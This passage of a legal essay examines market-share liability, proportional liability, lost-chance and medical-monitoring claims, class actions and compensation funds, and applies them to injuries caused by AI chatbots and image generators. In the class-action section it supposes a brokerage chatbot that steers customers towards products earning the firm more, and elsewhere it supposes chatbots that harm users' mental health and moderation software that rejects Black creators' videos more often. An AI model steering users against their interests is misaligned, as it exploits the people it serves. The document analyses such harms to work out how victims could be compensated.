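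Sindell also argued that the companies had acted in concert. Under this theory, a drag racer may have to pay for a crash involving the other racer's car. The DES makers had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing. The court replied that companies in every industry do this, and that copying a competitor is not the same as agreeing with it to sell an untested drug. The shared formula did not prove a common plan either, because federal law required every maker to use it.

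The third theory, industry-wide liability, came from a 1972 federal case about 13 children injured by exploding blasting caps. The explosions tended to destroy any evidence of who had made the caps. The six defendants made up almost the whole American industry and had left some of their safety work to a trade association, so the judge thought that they might have controlled the risk jointly. California's judges doubted that this reasoning could extend to 200 drug companies, which had not left safety to a trade association and followed standards that the government had largely set.

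### Counting pills instead of companies

The court then modified the hunters' rule. A few large companies had made most of the pills, so the chance that the right one was among the five in court was higher than five in 200. Sindell said that Eli Lilly and five or six others had made 90 per cent of the pills. If so, there was a 90 per cent chance that one of those companies had made the ones her mother took.

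The court therefore held that a claimant must sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken. The burden of proof then shifts to those companies, and each pays damages in proportion to its market share unless it proves that it could not have made the pills. One of the companies Sindell sued had already escaped liability by showing that it did not make DES until after she was born. Companies could also bring other makers into the case.

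The idea came from an article by a law student, Naomi Sheiner, who suggested requiring that the companies sued together account for 75 to 80 per cent of the market. The court set no figure, but it adopted her argument that the rule is fair to the companies. Suppose a company made a fifth of all DES, and 100 women each suffered a loss of $1 million. If everyone knew whose pills each mother had taken, the company would pay the whole loss in about 20 cases, or $20 million. Under market-share liability it pays a fifth of the loss in all 100 cases, which also comes to $20 million.

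Justice Richardson, writing for the three dissenting judges, objected that a company might have to pay even though it had probably played no part in the claimant's injury. He thought that giving the companies a burden they could not meet guaranteed that claimants would win on causation. He accused the majority of choosing defendants for their wealth. He also thought the rule treated DES claimants better than ordinary claimants, who recover nothing if the one company that injured them is insolvent. He warned that if other states did not follow California, the few companies that could be sued there would pay for the injuries caused by all the others.

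Across many cases, Sheiner's arithmetic overcomes Richardson's objection about causation, but only if every pill was equally dangerous and the market shares are accurate. Richardson's comparison with ordinary claimants was harder to answer in 1980, because the majority had not said who would pay the share of companies that were not in the case.

### Who bears the missing share

Christine Murphy developed cancer at 23 and sued only one maker, Squibb, which she said had sold 10 per cent of the country's DES. In *Murphy v. E. R. Squibb & Sons, Inc* (1985), the Supreme Court of California held that 10 per cent was not a substantial share, because there was a 90 per cent chance that another company had made the pills.

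In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the same court settled the question it had left open in *Sindell*. It held unanimously that liability is several, so each company pays only its own share even if others are insolvent or out of reach. The court rejected the claimants' proposal to increase the shares of the companies in court until they totalled 100 per cent, because companies would then pay for more harm than they had caused. It also ruled out fraud claims under market-share liability, because fraud depends on what a particular company knew, which sales figures cannot show.

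Richardson's comparison no longer holds after *Brown*, because a DES claimant now loses the share of any company that is insolvent. But *Brown* also makes *Murphy* hard to defend, because Squibb would have owed only 10 per cent of Murphy's loss whether or not she had sued anyone else. Justice Kaus raised this objection in his *Murphy* dissent. The Supreme Court of California replied in *Brown* that the threshold makes it less unjust to shift the burden of proof. That concern made sense for the two hunters, each of whom risked paying for the whole injury, but it has little force when a company can never owe more than its share.

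### Other answers to the same problem

In 1984 Missouri's highest court refused to help women who could not identify the maker, and the highest courts of Iowa and Illinois later did the same. Iowa's judges thought that only the legislature should make such a change. Wisconsin's supreme court let Therese Collins's case continue because the state's constitution promises a remedy for every injury. It considered market shares too difficult to prove, so it told juries to divide the loss according to the risk each company had created for the claimant, with sales as only one factor. Washington's supreme court presumed that the companies in court had equal shares adding up to 100 per cent. A company can prove that its real share was smaller, but those that cannot must make up the difference.

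By 1989 New York had nearly 500 DES cases pending, including some the legislature had revived after the deadline to sue had passed. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), Chief Judge Wachtler noted that California's courts had spent years arguing over local market shares before settling on national ones. New York's highest court used national shares from the start. Wachtler conceded that payments would not match the harm each company had caused in New York. The court instead based liability on the risk each company had created for the public as a whole.

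Because of this change, a company that sold DES for use in pregnancy has to pay its share in New York even if it proves that the claimant's mother took another company's pills. Only a company that never sold DES for that use can avoid liability. Wachtler thought it would be a "windfall" for a company to escape because its pills were easier to recognise or because it had supplied only certain pharmacies.

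Page (2019), in *Write This Down*, defends the use of national market shares with an example. Two companies supply two pharmacies. Company A supplies 90 per cent of the DES at the first and 10 per cent at the second, and company B supplies the rest. One customer of each pharmacy has a daughter who develops cancer. The first pharmacy's records survive, so A pays 90 per cent of that daughter's loss. The second pharmacy has burned down, so the court presumes equal shares and A pays half of the second daughter's loss. If the losses are equal, A pays 70 per cent of the total although it supplied only half the pills. National shares avoid this problem because they do not depend on which pharmacy kept its records.

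New York's rule matches what each company pays to the harm it caused only if claimants can use the rule in every state. If Missouri doesn't adopt it, a company that sold mainly there would pay New York women for injuries it had probably not caused, and might pay nothing to the Missouri women it had injured. California's rule at least lets a company with good evidence avoid paying for injuries from another company's pills.

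The Supreme Court of the Netherlands rejected market-share liability in October 1992. It held that any maker that had wrongly put DES on the market in the relevant period was liable for a daughter's whole loss, unless it proved that its pills had not caused the injury. She did not have to sue all the makers. The court thought that dividing the loss by market share would unfairly leave her with the risk that some makers were insolvent or impossible to trace. Its rule moves that risk to the makers that can still pay, including very small ones.

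### A loss of $1 million

Suppose a woman has lost $1 million and sues three companies, which sold 40, 30 and 10 per cent of the DES in the national market. Under several liability, they pay $400,000, $300,000 and $100,000 respectively. She recovers $800,000 and bears the remaining $200,000.

The 30 per cent firm then finds an old delivery book proving that it did not supply her mother's pharmacy. In California it pays nothing, and because *Brown* does not let the court increase the other firms' shares, she recovers $500,000. In New York the delivery book makes no difference, and she still recovers $800,000. The table adds the rules in Washington and the Netherlands. For Washington, it assumes that the largest firm has lost its sales records and so cannot prove its market share.

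| Rule | Recovery if no firm clears itself | Recovery if the 30% firm proves it did not supply the dose | What the other two firms then pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (*Brown*) | $800,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 and $100,000 |
| New York (*Hymowitz*) | $800,000 | $800,000 | $400,000 and $100,000, with $300,000 from the 30% firm |
| Washington | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $900,000 and $100,000 |
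| Netherlands | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Either can be made to pay it all |

California's figure is arguably too low. Once the firm with 30 per cent of the market is ruled out, the pills must have come from the other 70 per cent. The chance that the largest firm made them rises from 40 to 57 per cent, and the chance for the smallest rises from 10 to 14 per cent. Holding the two firms liable on that basis would give the woman about $714,000. *Brown* rejected increases meant to guarantee full payment, but it did not discuss this smaller correction.

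Without the correction, companies pay for less harm than they cause. Suppose 100 women each lose $1 million, and the largest firm made the pills in 40 of the cases. If it can prove it didn't make the pills in 20 of the other 60, it pays 40% of the loss, or $400,000, in each of the remaining 80. It then pays $32 million in total, although it caused $40 million of harm. New York avoids this shortfall by making the firm pay in all 100 cases, but that means ignoring good evidence in the 20 where it could clear itself.

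### Lead paint, guns and asbestos

Claimants soon tried to use market-share liability for other products, and most courts refused. In 1999 a New York appeal court rejected it for lead paint because manufacturers had added different amounts of lead to their paints. Page reports similar reasoning about asbestos, which companies put in varying proportions into many products, including home insulation and car parts. A company's asbestos sales were therefore a poor measure of how dangerous its products were. Judges also refused to apply the rule to cigarettes, because smokers should know which brands they smoked, and to breast implants, which differed in design and warnings.

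In 2001, New York's highest court rejected a claim by relatives of people killed with handguns, who alleged that manufacturers had marketed the guns so carelessly that they reached criminals. The court pointed out that guns are not identical and that investigators can often identify the maker. More importantly, each company had marketed its guns differently. A careful company with large sales might have supplied fewer guns to criminals than a careless company with small sales, so dividing the damages in proportion to sales would have made the careful company pay too much.

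Wisconsin was the main exception. Steven Thomas, born in 1990, had lead poisoning as a small child in Milwaukee. Two of the houses he had lived in were built in 1900 and 1905. His landlords' insurers paid him about $324,000 in settlements. He also sued the companies that had made white lead carbonate, a pigment used in old house paint, but he could not identify which of them had made the pigment on the walls.

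The trial judge thought the case differed from *Collins* in five ways. Thomas had already obtained a remedy from his landlords. The paint could have been applied at any time over most of a century, whereas Collins's mother took DES during a single pregnancy. Many sources of lead can cause lead poisoning, whereas DES caused a rare cancer. The pigments and the amounts that paint makers used varied. The pigment companies had not controlled how the paint was made or how landlords maintained their houses.

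In *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin nevertheless allowed his claim to continue. It held that the pigment companies were not excused for their own wrong because the landlords had paid for theirs. The pigment came in three chemical forms, but Thomas's expert said that all of them were equally toxic once in the body. The paints also differed in how much pigment they contained, which that evidence does not address. The long period is a bigger difficulty, because a company that made pigment for only a few years would find it almost impossible to prove that none of it was on Thomas's walls. A dissent observed that Wisconsin had become the only state to allow this kind of collective liability for lead paint on similar facts.

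Legislatures, by contrast, have mostly restricted market-share liability. Ohio and Georgia have banned it by statute. Wisconsin's legislature passed an act intended to overturn *Thomas*. The act requires the products to be chemically and physically identical, and claimants must sue the makers of at least 80 per cent of them within 25 years of the defendant's last sale. Page notes that the 25-year limit could have barred claims by some of the DES daughters.

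### What the rule needs in order to work

Sheiner's arithmetic and the later cases suggest four conditions for dividing a loss among companies by their sales. The products must be interchangeable, so that any maker's version could have caused the injury, and each unit must carry about the same risk. In a Californian case of 1978, a man injured by a defective fencing sabre could not tell which of two companies had made it, because someone had mixed it with other sabres after the accident. He lost because he had not shown that both companies had sold defective sabres. Dividing the loss by sales would have charged a company that might have done nothing wrong.

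The court must be able to measure the market, at least roughly, for the period when the injury happened. Finally, the claimant must be unable to identify the maker despite a proper search. A claimant who can identify the maker has an ordinary case against it. If she could choose market-share liability instead, she might hide the maker's identity when it was bankrupt.

Hawaii's supreme court relaxed the equal-risk condition in 1991. The claimant had caught HIV from Factor VIII, a blood-clotting protein, and could not tell which of four manufacturers had supplied the contaminated dose. Every DES pill was harmful, but Factor VIII was dangerous only if a donor was infected, so the risk could vary with how carefully each company screened its donors. The court allowed him to use market-share liability anyway. Page criticises the judges for not explaining why this difference did not matter.

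### Does AI meet the conditions?

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, thinks market-share liability suits AI well. A few very large companies dominate the industry, so a claimant could bring most of the market into court by suing a handful of them. Lior adds that their models rest on similar methods, and that some of the damage may appear only years later, as it did with the drug DES. Possible examples include harm from AI-assisted gene editing and from long-undetected errors in facial recognition.

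The argument about concentration is sound, but a concentrated industry also makes it easier to work out which company caused the harm. Most people know which chatbot they use, and the company usually has an account history to confirm it. Page expected that digital records would make it increasingly rare for a maker to be unidentifiable. Market-share liability would not help someone who knows which chatbot she used but has trouble proving that it made her ill.

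Two developers may train language models in much the same way but choose different data, test them differently and set different limits on what the models will say to a user in distress, so similar methods do not make models interchangeable. In this respect, the models are more like lead paint, whose makers used the same ingredient in different amounts, than like DES. Lior also defends shared liability on moral grounds, because companies in an industry learn from one another's products and work to the same safety standards. But the California court rejected a similar argument in *Sindell*, holding that copying competitors does not make a company responsible for their products.

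A chatbot is also more like Factor VIII than DES because most of its replies are harmless, and how often it gives a dangerous one depends on how careful its developer was. A claimant would therefore need a court willing to follow Hawaii's example.

Pooled outputs come closer to meeting the conditions. Suppose the app that Ruth used sent her messages to models from two developers and did not record which one answered. The app's bills might still show that developer A handled 60 per cent of its traffic and developer B 40 per cent, which would give a court a small, well-measured market. If testing showed that A's model gives a dangerous reply once in a million messages and B's model four times in a million, A would produce about 60 of every 220 dangerous replies, or 27 per cent. California's rule, which divides the loss by market share, would still make A pay 60 per cent. Wisconsin's rule, which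 divides it by risk, would be fairer if the tests were reliable. Ruth would still have to show that both developers were at fault.

Companies that run copies of the same freely downloadable model come closer to offering an identical product. Page raises a similar possibility with 3D printing, where many people might make the same object from one company's blueprint. If nobody knows which company's copy produced a harmful reply, it could be reasonable to divide the loss by each company's share of use, provided they had not altered the model or added different safety filters. But the developer would be known, so the claimant might sue it for a flaw in the original model. Dividing the loss among the companies running the model would matter mainly if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, or if those companies had all made the same careless mistake.

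Untraceable synthetic media is the clearest case in which a victim cannot identify the company behind the product. A woman may find a fake sexual image of herself online with nothing in the file to show which generator produced it. But the market would be hard to measure, because people can run image generators on their own computers, where no company counts the images. The generators also carry different risks, since one company may block requests for sexual images of real people while another advertises that it allows them. If a court divided her loss among the companies according to how many images each one's generator produces, the company that blocked such requests could pay the most. The argument against market-share liability for guns applies here almost unchanged. She may also be able to find the person who made the image, even if she cannot identify the software.

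Lior suggests that market-share liability would encourage AI companies to document and track their products. Whether it does depends on which version a court adopts. Under California's version, a company could avoid paying by using complete logs to prove that its model did not write the harmful message, so it would have good reason to keep them. Under New York's, the same company could still have to pay its share despite that proof if the other companies had kept no logs.

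## Can the law compensate harm that shows up only in statistics?

Market-share liability does not help chatbot users who know which company to sue but cannot prove that its product made them ill. If people who never use chatbots get the same illness, the only evidence may be that users get it more often.

### Doubling the risk

Suppose 100,000 people use a companion chatbot for a year, and 50 of them would develop a certain psychiatric illness even without it. If 80 fall ill and researchers rule out every other explanation for the increase, the chatbot caused 30 of the cases, but nobody can tell which 30. Each patient can show a chance of 30 in 80, or 37.5 per cent, that the chatbot made her ill. The balance of probabilities requires more than 50 per cent, so all 80 lose their claims. If 110 fall ill, the chatbot caused 60 cases and each patient's chance is 54.5 per cent. All 110 receive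 full compensation, including the 50 who would have been ill anyway.

The result changes once there are more than 100 cases, twice the expected number. Epidemiologists call the ratio of actual to expected cases the relative risk, which is 1.6 in the first example and 2.2 in the second. The probability that the chatbot caused a given case is (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk, which is above 50 per cent when the relative risk is above 2. This is why courts often ask whether an exposure more than doubled the risk.

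*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for judges, reports that American courts disagree about how strictly to apply the test. Some require a relative risk above 2, while others accept a lower figure, for example if the claimant can rule out other known causes of her illness. The UK Supreme Court judges expressed differing views on the test in Mrs Costello's mesothelioma case, but did not need to settle the matter.

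Green and colleagues stress that lawyers devised this threshold and that epidemiologists would not use it. It depends on several assumptions, including that the study's result is sound. In their hypothetical study, drinkers have twice the risk of emphysema, a lung disease, but only because more of them smoke. Among smokers, drinkers and non-drinkers have the same risk, and the same is true among non-smokers. A chatbot study could go wrong in the same way if people who are already becoming ill spend more time talking to chatbots.

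The test also applies the average probability to every patient. Suppose all 30 extra cases occur among a tenth of the users, who share some vulnerability to the chatbot but would otherwise be no more likely to fall ill. That group would have 35 cases instead of 5, so the chance that the chatbot was responsible would be 86 per cent for each of its patients and zero for the other 45. A court would have to use the average of 37.5 per cent, which is wrong for all of them, until researchers identified the vulnerability.

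Counting cases can also miss people whose illness the chatbot merely brought forward. If it made 50 people ill five years earlier than they would have been otherwise, a lifetime study would find no extra cases, although all 50 lost five healthy years. The formula also fails when two causes strengthen each other. Green and colleagues give relative risks for lung cancer of about 10 for smoking and 5 for asbestos, but 50 to 60 for both together. If losing a job and relying on a chatbot combined in a similar way, the average user's risk would be a poor estimate of Ruth's.

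Some scholars object to applying group figures to individuals at all. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out that courts often reject bare statistics in other kinds of cases. In a standard example, a bus runs someone over, and the only evidence against a company is that it owns 80 per cent of the buses in town. Most judges would want more evidence than that. The law professor Alexandra Lahav argues that even if smoking causes 80 per cent of smokers' lung cancers, whether to hold a cigarette company liable for one smoker's cancer is a question of values. In *Cancel Causation*, a critique of her essay, the lawyer Schachtman replies that doctors rely on group figures whenever they prescribe a drug, and that tobacco companies once made the same argument against the evidence on smoking. He is right that the figures are evidence about the individual, but they cannot settle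 whether someone with a 37.5 per cent chance should receive nothing, which is the choice Lahav has in mind.

### Paying in proportion

Under proportional liability, each claimant receives her loss multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused it. If each patient in the first example lost $1 million, each receives $375,000. The 80 payments total $30 million, which is the cost of the 30 illnesses the chatbot caused. The same method works for any number of cases. If O people fall ill, E would have fallen ill anyway, and each loses L, then every patient receives L × (O − E) ÷ O. The O payments total L × (O − E), which is the harm the company caused.

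| Cases (50 expected) | Harm caused | Probability of causation | Company pays under the usual rule | Company pays under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $30 million | 37.5% | Nothing | $30 million |
| 100 | $50 million | 50% | Nothing | $50 million |
| 101 | $51 million | 50.5% | $101 million | $51 million |
| 110 | $60 million | 54.5% | $110 million | $60 million |

Rosenberg (1984) made the best-known case for such a rule in *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases*. He argued that the usual standard of proof and the cost of trying claims one at a time prevent most victims of mass exposure from suing, so the law neither compensates them nor deters the companies. He wanted courts to hear the claims together and make each company pay for its share of the total injuries.

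The economist Steven Shavell examined how a fixed threshold affects companies' behaviour. He showed in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (1985) that it can make a company pay too little if its probability of causation is usually below the line, and too much if it is usually above. In the first example, a safety programme costing $10 million might prevent all 30 illnesses. The programme would save the company nothing under the usual rule, because the company owes nothing for the illnesses, but would save it $30 million in damages under proportional liability. The usual rule also gives a company with 110 cases a strong reason to reduce them to 100 and then stop. By preventing ten illnesses, it would save $110 million in damages and owe nothing for the 50 it still caused.

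Proportional liability charges the company the right amount but pays much of it to the wrong people. In the first example, the 50 patients whom the chatbot did not harm receive $18.75 million of the $30 million. The 30 it did harm receive the remaining $11.25 million, which is $18.75 million short of full compensation. Rosenberg later wrote in *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases* that deterrence is the strongest justification for claims based on risk, and perhaps the only one. He also argued that collective proceedings give claimants the level of insurance they would rationally choose for themselves. That is plausible for the 80 patients in the first example, who cannot know whether the chatbot harmed them and would all receive nothing under the usual rule. Proportional liability is less attractive to the 110 patients in the second example, whose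 damages would fall by almost half.

Gifford (2006) raises a different objection. Proof that the defendant injured the claimant determines who can claim and who must pay. Legislatures dropped the traditional requirements for workers' compensation but wrote other limits into the statutes. Courts that relaxed proof of causation set no equivalent limits. A proportional rule with no minimum would let anyone with cancer sue every company that had added 1 per cent to her risk. An essay published by the National Academies ridicules this prospect and adds that the error in such estimates could be several hundred per cent.

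The essay is right about tiny risks. Even a perfect study of 80 cases leaves considerable uncertainty, because the number who fall ill varies by chance from year to year. By a standard calculation, 80 cases are compatible with a true average from about 63 to 100, which puts the probability of causation between 21 and 50 per cent. But errors near the threshold distort damages more under the usual rule. If researchers count 110 cases when the true average is 100, the company pays $110 million instead of nothing. Under proportional liability, the same mistake would add $10 million to what it pays. A proportional rule with a minimum, perhaps 20 per cent, would exclude the least reliable claims, though it would still create a smaller jump in liability at that minimum.

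### Lost chances

Few courts have adopted proportional liability for exposure to a dangerous product, but Pelled points out in *All-or-Nothing, or Something* that several doctrines already discount damages by probability, including one that compensates patients for a lost chance of recovery. Leslie Herskovits's doctors in Washington state allegedly took six months too long to diagnose his lung cancer, and his chance of surviving five years fell from 39 to 25 per cent. He would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis, so under the usual rule his widow would have had no claim.

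The Supreme Court of Washington let her case continue in *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983). Four of the judges treated the reduced chance itself as the injury, and the court adopted their reasoning in 2011. Under that approach, her damages would be about 14 per cent of the full value of the claim. Massachusetts's highest court upheld a similar award in 2008. A jury had found that a man with stomach cancer had a 37.5 per cent chance of survival when his doctor first missed it, and valued his death at $875,000. His family received 37.5 per cent of that, or $328,125.

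In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to compensate a patient for a reduced chance of a cure. A doctor had told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless when it was a lymphoma. The mistake delayed treatment by nine months and reduced his chance of a cure, defined as ten years without the disease, from 42 to 25 per cent. He lost by three votes to two. Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought it irrational to compensate a patient who loses a 55 per cent chance but not one who loses a 45 per cent chance. Lady Hale replied that if patients below 50 per cent could claim a proportion of their loss, defendants would want to pay only a proportion to those above it. Many claimants who now recover in full would then receive less, and every trial would need more expert evidence. Lord Hoffmann thought such a large change was a matter for Parliament.

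If a court held that a chatbot's developer owed a duty of care to someone like Gregg, a chatbot that told him not to worry about a lump would raise almost the same issue. Ruth's breakdown is harder to bring within the doctrine. She could argue that the chatbot took away a chance of staying well, but anyone exposed to a danger could argue the same, and the doctrine would in effect become proportional liability. American courts have mostly confined the doctrine to medical negligence, where the patient went to the doctor to protect that chance.

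### Check-ups before illness

Other claimants have sued for the cost of medical tests although they were not yet ill. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), a municipal landfill in New Jersey had leaked chemicals into the wells of more than 300 residents. The state's supreme court refused to compensate them for their increased risk of cancer, because no expert could say how large it was. But it upheld an award of about $8.2 million for regular medical examinations, reasoning that the pollution had made these necessary whether or not any of the residents later fell ill.

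The US Supreme Court was more cautious in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997). Michael Buckley had worked for three years in tunnels under New York's Grand Central Terminal, where asbestos covered him for about an hour a day. He had no symptoms but asked for $950 a year for check-ups. Justice Breyer, for the majority, held that the federal statute protecting railway workers did not entitle him to a lump sum for future tests. He noted that tens of millions of Americans might have had exposures that could justify monitoring, and worried that paying for it would use up money needed by people already ill.

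State courts remain divided over claims for medical monitoring. In 2009, Massachusetts's highest court allowed long-term smokers of Marlboro cigarettes to seek the cost of lung scans, but New York's refused a very similar claim in 2013. The supreme courts of New Hampshire and Delaware held in 2023 that an increased risk of disease is not an injury in itself. Vermont's legislature, by contrast, passed a statute in 2022 that lets people exposed to toxic substances claim for monitoring.

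Monitoring avoids the question of who caused an illness, because nobody is ill yet. But it can cost more than the harm. At Buckley's price, check-ups for all 100,000 chatbot users would cost $95 million a year, more than three times the $30 million of harm in the first example. They would make sense only for a smaller group at much higher risk, and only if early treatment could prevent or shorten the illness.

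### Liability for not finding out

Every rule so far requires someone to have measured the risk. The company is often best placed to do that but may have good reason not to, since a study could become evidence against it. In 1997 the law professor Margaret Berger proposed a scheme to stop companies benefiting from not studying a risk. Pierce describes it in *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts*. A claimant would prove that the company exposed her to a toxic substance, that she had an illness of a type the substance might cause, and that the company had negligently failed to test the substance or to warn people. The company would then have to prove that its product could not have caused the illness, or that something else did. Berger accepted that the company could rarely prove either.

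In return, claimants might receive less than full damages. *Daubert and Its Discontents* (Allen and Nafisi, 2010) reports that Berger suggested excluding compensation for pain and suffering, or paying fixed sums. She ruled out punitive damages because the rule already penalised the company's indifference. Allen and Nafisi reply that the remaining damages are still largely punitive, because they depend on the company's wrongdoing and go to claimants who are ill, whether or not the company caused the illness.

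The chatbot example supports their criticism. Even if the chatbot is harmless, 50 of its 100,000 users will fall ill, and a company that had never studied the risk might have to compensate all 50. An equally careless company whose product might cause only a rare disease would pay almost nothing. The penalty would therefore depend on how common the illness is rather than how negligent the company was.

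Pierce's main objection is that courts cannot judge how much testing is enough. He imagines Tom Smith, a dying cancer patient who drank orange juice and coffee every morning. Both drinks contain natural substances that cause cancer in animals, so under Berger's rule Smith could sue the drinks' makers for inadequate testing. A basic laboratory test cost less than $10,000 at the time, while testing a new drug cost an estimated $231 million on average. A jury would have little basis for choosing a figure in between. Pierce still accepts that Berger identified a real problem. Nobody had run any toxicity test on about 80 per cent of the roughly 48,500 unregulated chemicals then in use.

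Lahav (2020) offers a more modest solution in *The Knowledge Remedy*. As Jotwell explains it, a judge who finds real uncertainty about whether a substance can cause the claimant's illness could order the defendant to pay for research. Wagner (2022) builds on the idea in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, arguing that companies should have to investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. A settlement has already produced such research. After contaminating drinking water in West Virginia and Ohio with C8, a chemical used to make Teflon, DuPont agreed in 2005 to fund a panel of three independent epidemiologists. Using data on about 69,000 people, the panel had found probable links between C8 and six diseases by 2012. DuPont could not then dispute that C8 can cause those six diseases, and residents could not sue over diseases for which the panel had found no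 probable link. In 2017 DuPont and a company it had spun off settled about 3,550 claims for $671 million.

That research took seven years. An AI company could study injuries that appear within weeks much faster, because it already records how its users behave and can compare two versions of a chatbot on randomly chosen groups. This weakens Pierce's objection about cost and makes it harder to excuse a company that doesn't look for such injuries. Claimants currently cannot do this research themselves. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) found that cases with merit often end in settlement or dismissal because the decisive facts are inside proprietary models, platform logs and protected databases.

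### Proving AI injuries for a group

Even full access to the data may not reveal who the victims are. A 2026 article in the Washington University Law Review calls such injuries "probabilistic wrongs" and argues that class actions, in which one case decides many people's claims, could provide a remedy. In one of its examples, based on a lawsuit against Google, a video platform's moderation software rejects Black creators' videos about 20 per cent more often than similar videos by others. Of every 120 rejections of Black creators' videos, 20 are due to bias, but no creator can prove that hers is one of them.

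In another example, a brokerage's chatbot steers customers towards products that earn the firm more. A neutral chatbot would have recommended those products to 4,000 people, but this one recommends them to 5,000. The article suggests calculating the damages for the 1,000 extra people and dividing the money among all 5,000, so that each receives 20 per cent of a full award. This is Rosenberg's rule applied to software, and it has the same defect, since it compensates 4,000 people for advice they would have received anyway.

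Running a neutral chatbot on every customer's messages would not reliably identify the 1,000, because chatbots vary their replies at random and may give the same customer different advice each time. Repeating the test thousands of times would give a probability. Suppose the firm's chatbot recommends the costly product to one customer in 60 per cent of runs, and a neutral one does so in 30 per cent. By the formula for relative risk, there is a 50 per cent chance that the bias caused her loss. The article adds that several models can be neutral on average yet treat the same person differently. If a second neutral model recommended the product to her in 20 per cent of runs, the probability would be 67 per cent, and if a third did so in 40 per cent, it would be 33 per cent. Whether she won under the usual rule would depend on which neutral model the court chose.

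The article also describes "aggregate wrongs", in which no individual has a claim but the group appears to. For example, a developer might unlawfully train a language model on thousands of little-known books. Removing any one book would not change the developer's profits, so no author can show that the developer gained from hers, but the model could not be sold if all the books were removed. Courts have no general doctrine that lets a class win when none of its members could win alone. A judge might be able to extend the law of unjust enrichment, which makes people give up gains they should not keep, but other claims would probably need a statute.

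American procedure is a serious obstacle to both kinds of claim. In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million women who alleged discrimination over pay and promotion, and criticised a plan to calculate damages from a sample of them. *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions* reads that case and later ones as allowing statistical proof only if it gives accurate answers for each claimant, and argues that machine learning can provide them. Averages cannot. *Personalized Class Actions* notes that they make the defendant pay the right total but give some claimants too much and others too little. Machine learning might help where victims differ in ways the data reveal, but it cannot work out what a chatbot would have told a particular customer on a particular day if part of the answer was random.

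Another difficulty is that every class member must have suffered a concrete harm to receive damages in a federal court, as the Supreme Court held in 2021 when it ruled against people with false terrorist warnings on their credit files. The brokerage could argue that 4,000 of its 5,000 customers had suffered no such harm. A legislature could make the biased advice itself a legal wrong and set a fixed payment for everyone who received the advice. But customers without a concrete harm might still have to sue in a state court, unless the firm's terms of service required them to go to arbitration one by one.

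## When have compensation funds replaced lawsuits?

A legislature can move a whole class of injuries out of the courts and into a compensation fund. Claimants usually get easier proof and faster payment. In return, they accept fixed or capped sums and often give up some or all of their right to sue, as injured workers did under workers' compensation. A fund may therefore pay people who can prove only their exposure and illness and would win nothing in court, but it may pay less than a jury would award to someone with strong evidence against a careless company.

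### Four designs

In 1972 a Japanese court held six companies liable for asthma and other lung disease around their factories in the port of Yokkaichi. Parliament passed a compensation law the following year. For air pollution, the government designated 41 areas and listed four diseases, including asthma and chronic bronchitis. People with a listed disease qualified if they had lived or worked in a designated area for long enough, generally one to three years. They did not have to prove what had caused the disease. Asthma has many causes, so Parliament accepted that some people whom the smoke had not harmed would be paid. Factories across the country supplied 80 per cent of the money through a charge on their sulphur emissions, and a vehicle tax supplied the rest.

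About 100,000 people were receiving benefits by the late 1980s. By then, factories had cut their sulphur emissions steeply, but the number of patients had kept growing, so the charge per unit of sulphur had to rise. Companies objected that they were paying for illnesses their current emissions had not caused, and in 1988 the government stopped accepting new air pollution patients. The law had never barred lawsuits, and asthma patients in Tokyo later sued carmakers over exhaust fumes. The carmakers settled in 2007 and helped pay for a new medical scheme.

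Congress created the American vaccine injury programme in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. The programme has a table that lists injuries for each vaccine and the period within which symptoms must begin, such as a shoulder injury that starts within 48 hours of an injection. If a claimant's injury matches the table, the government has to prove that something else probably caused it. She must use the programme before suing a manufacturer. She can then reject its decision and sue, but the Supreme Court held in 2011 that she cannot argue that the company should have designed a safer vaccine.

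The money comes from a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against. HRSA, the agency that runs the programme, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that people had filed 30,096 petitions by August 2026. Officials and judges had decided 26,670 of them and compensated almost exactly half. Awards to claimants came to $5.02 billion, an average of about $378,000 per successful petition, and lawyers' fees and costs brought the total to $5.67 billion. Although the scheme was meant to be quick, a decision takes two to three years.

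Radiation schemes use a calculation instead of a list. British Nuclear Fuels, a state-owned company, agreed one with its trade unions in 1982, after families of dead workers had begun legal claims. Experts use a worker's recorded radiation dose, age and type of cancer to estimate the probability that radiation at work caused the cancer. The scheme pays full compensation if the probability is at least 50 per cent, three-quarters at 40 per cent, half at 30 per cent and a quarter at 20 per cent. This is a stepped version of proportional liability. The employers have paid roughly one claim in ten, because most workers' doses were too low for the probability to reach 20 per cent. A family can still sue instead of claiming under the scheme.

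The United States has used a similar calculation for nuclear weapons workers since 2001, but the federal government pays and the award is all or nothing. A worker with cancer receives $150,000 and medical costs if the probability that radiation caused it reaches 50 per cent. Officials use the top of the uncertainty range instead of the best estimate, so a worker with a best estimate of 20 per cent and a range that reaches 55 receives the full sum. Even so, only about a quarter of workers with calculated doses qualify. Where records are too poor to calculate a dose, the government can presume that radiation caused any of 22 cancers in people who worked at a site for 250 days. Including a part that covers toxic chemicals, the programme has paid more than $25 billion.

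Asbestos trusts began with Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, which filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the asbestos claims against it. The court let the company stay in business but sent all present and future claims to a trust, which opened in 1988. Congress wrote this arrangement into bankruptcy law in 1994. A claimant sends a trust her medical records and evidence that she was exposed to the company's products, and the trust pays a percentage of a set value for her disease.

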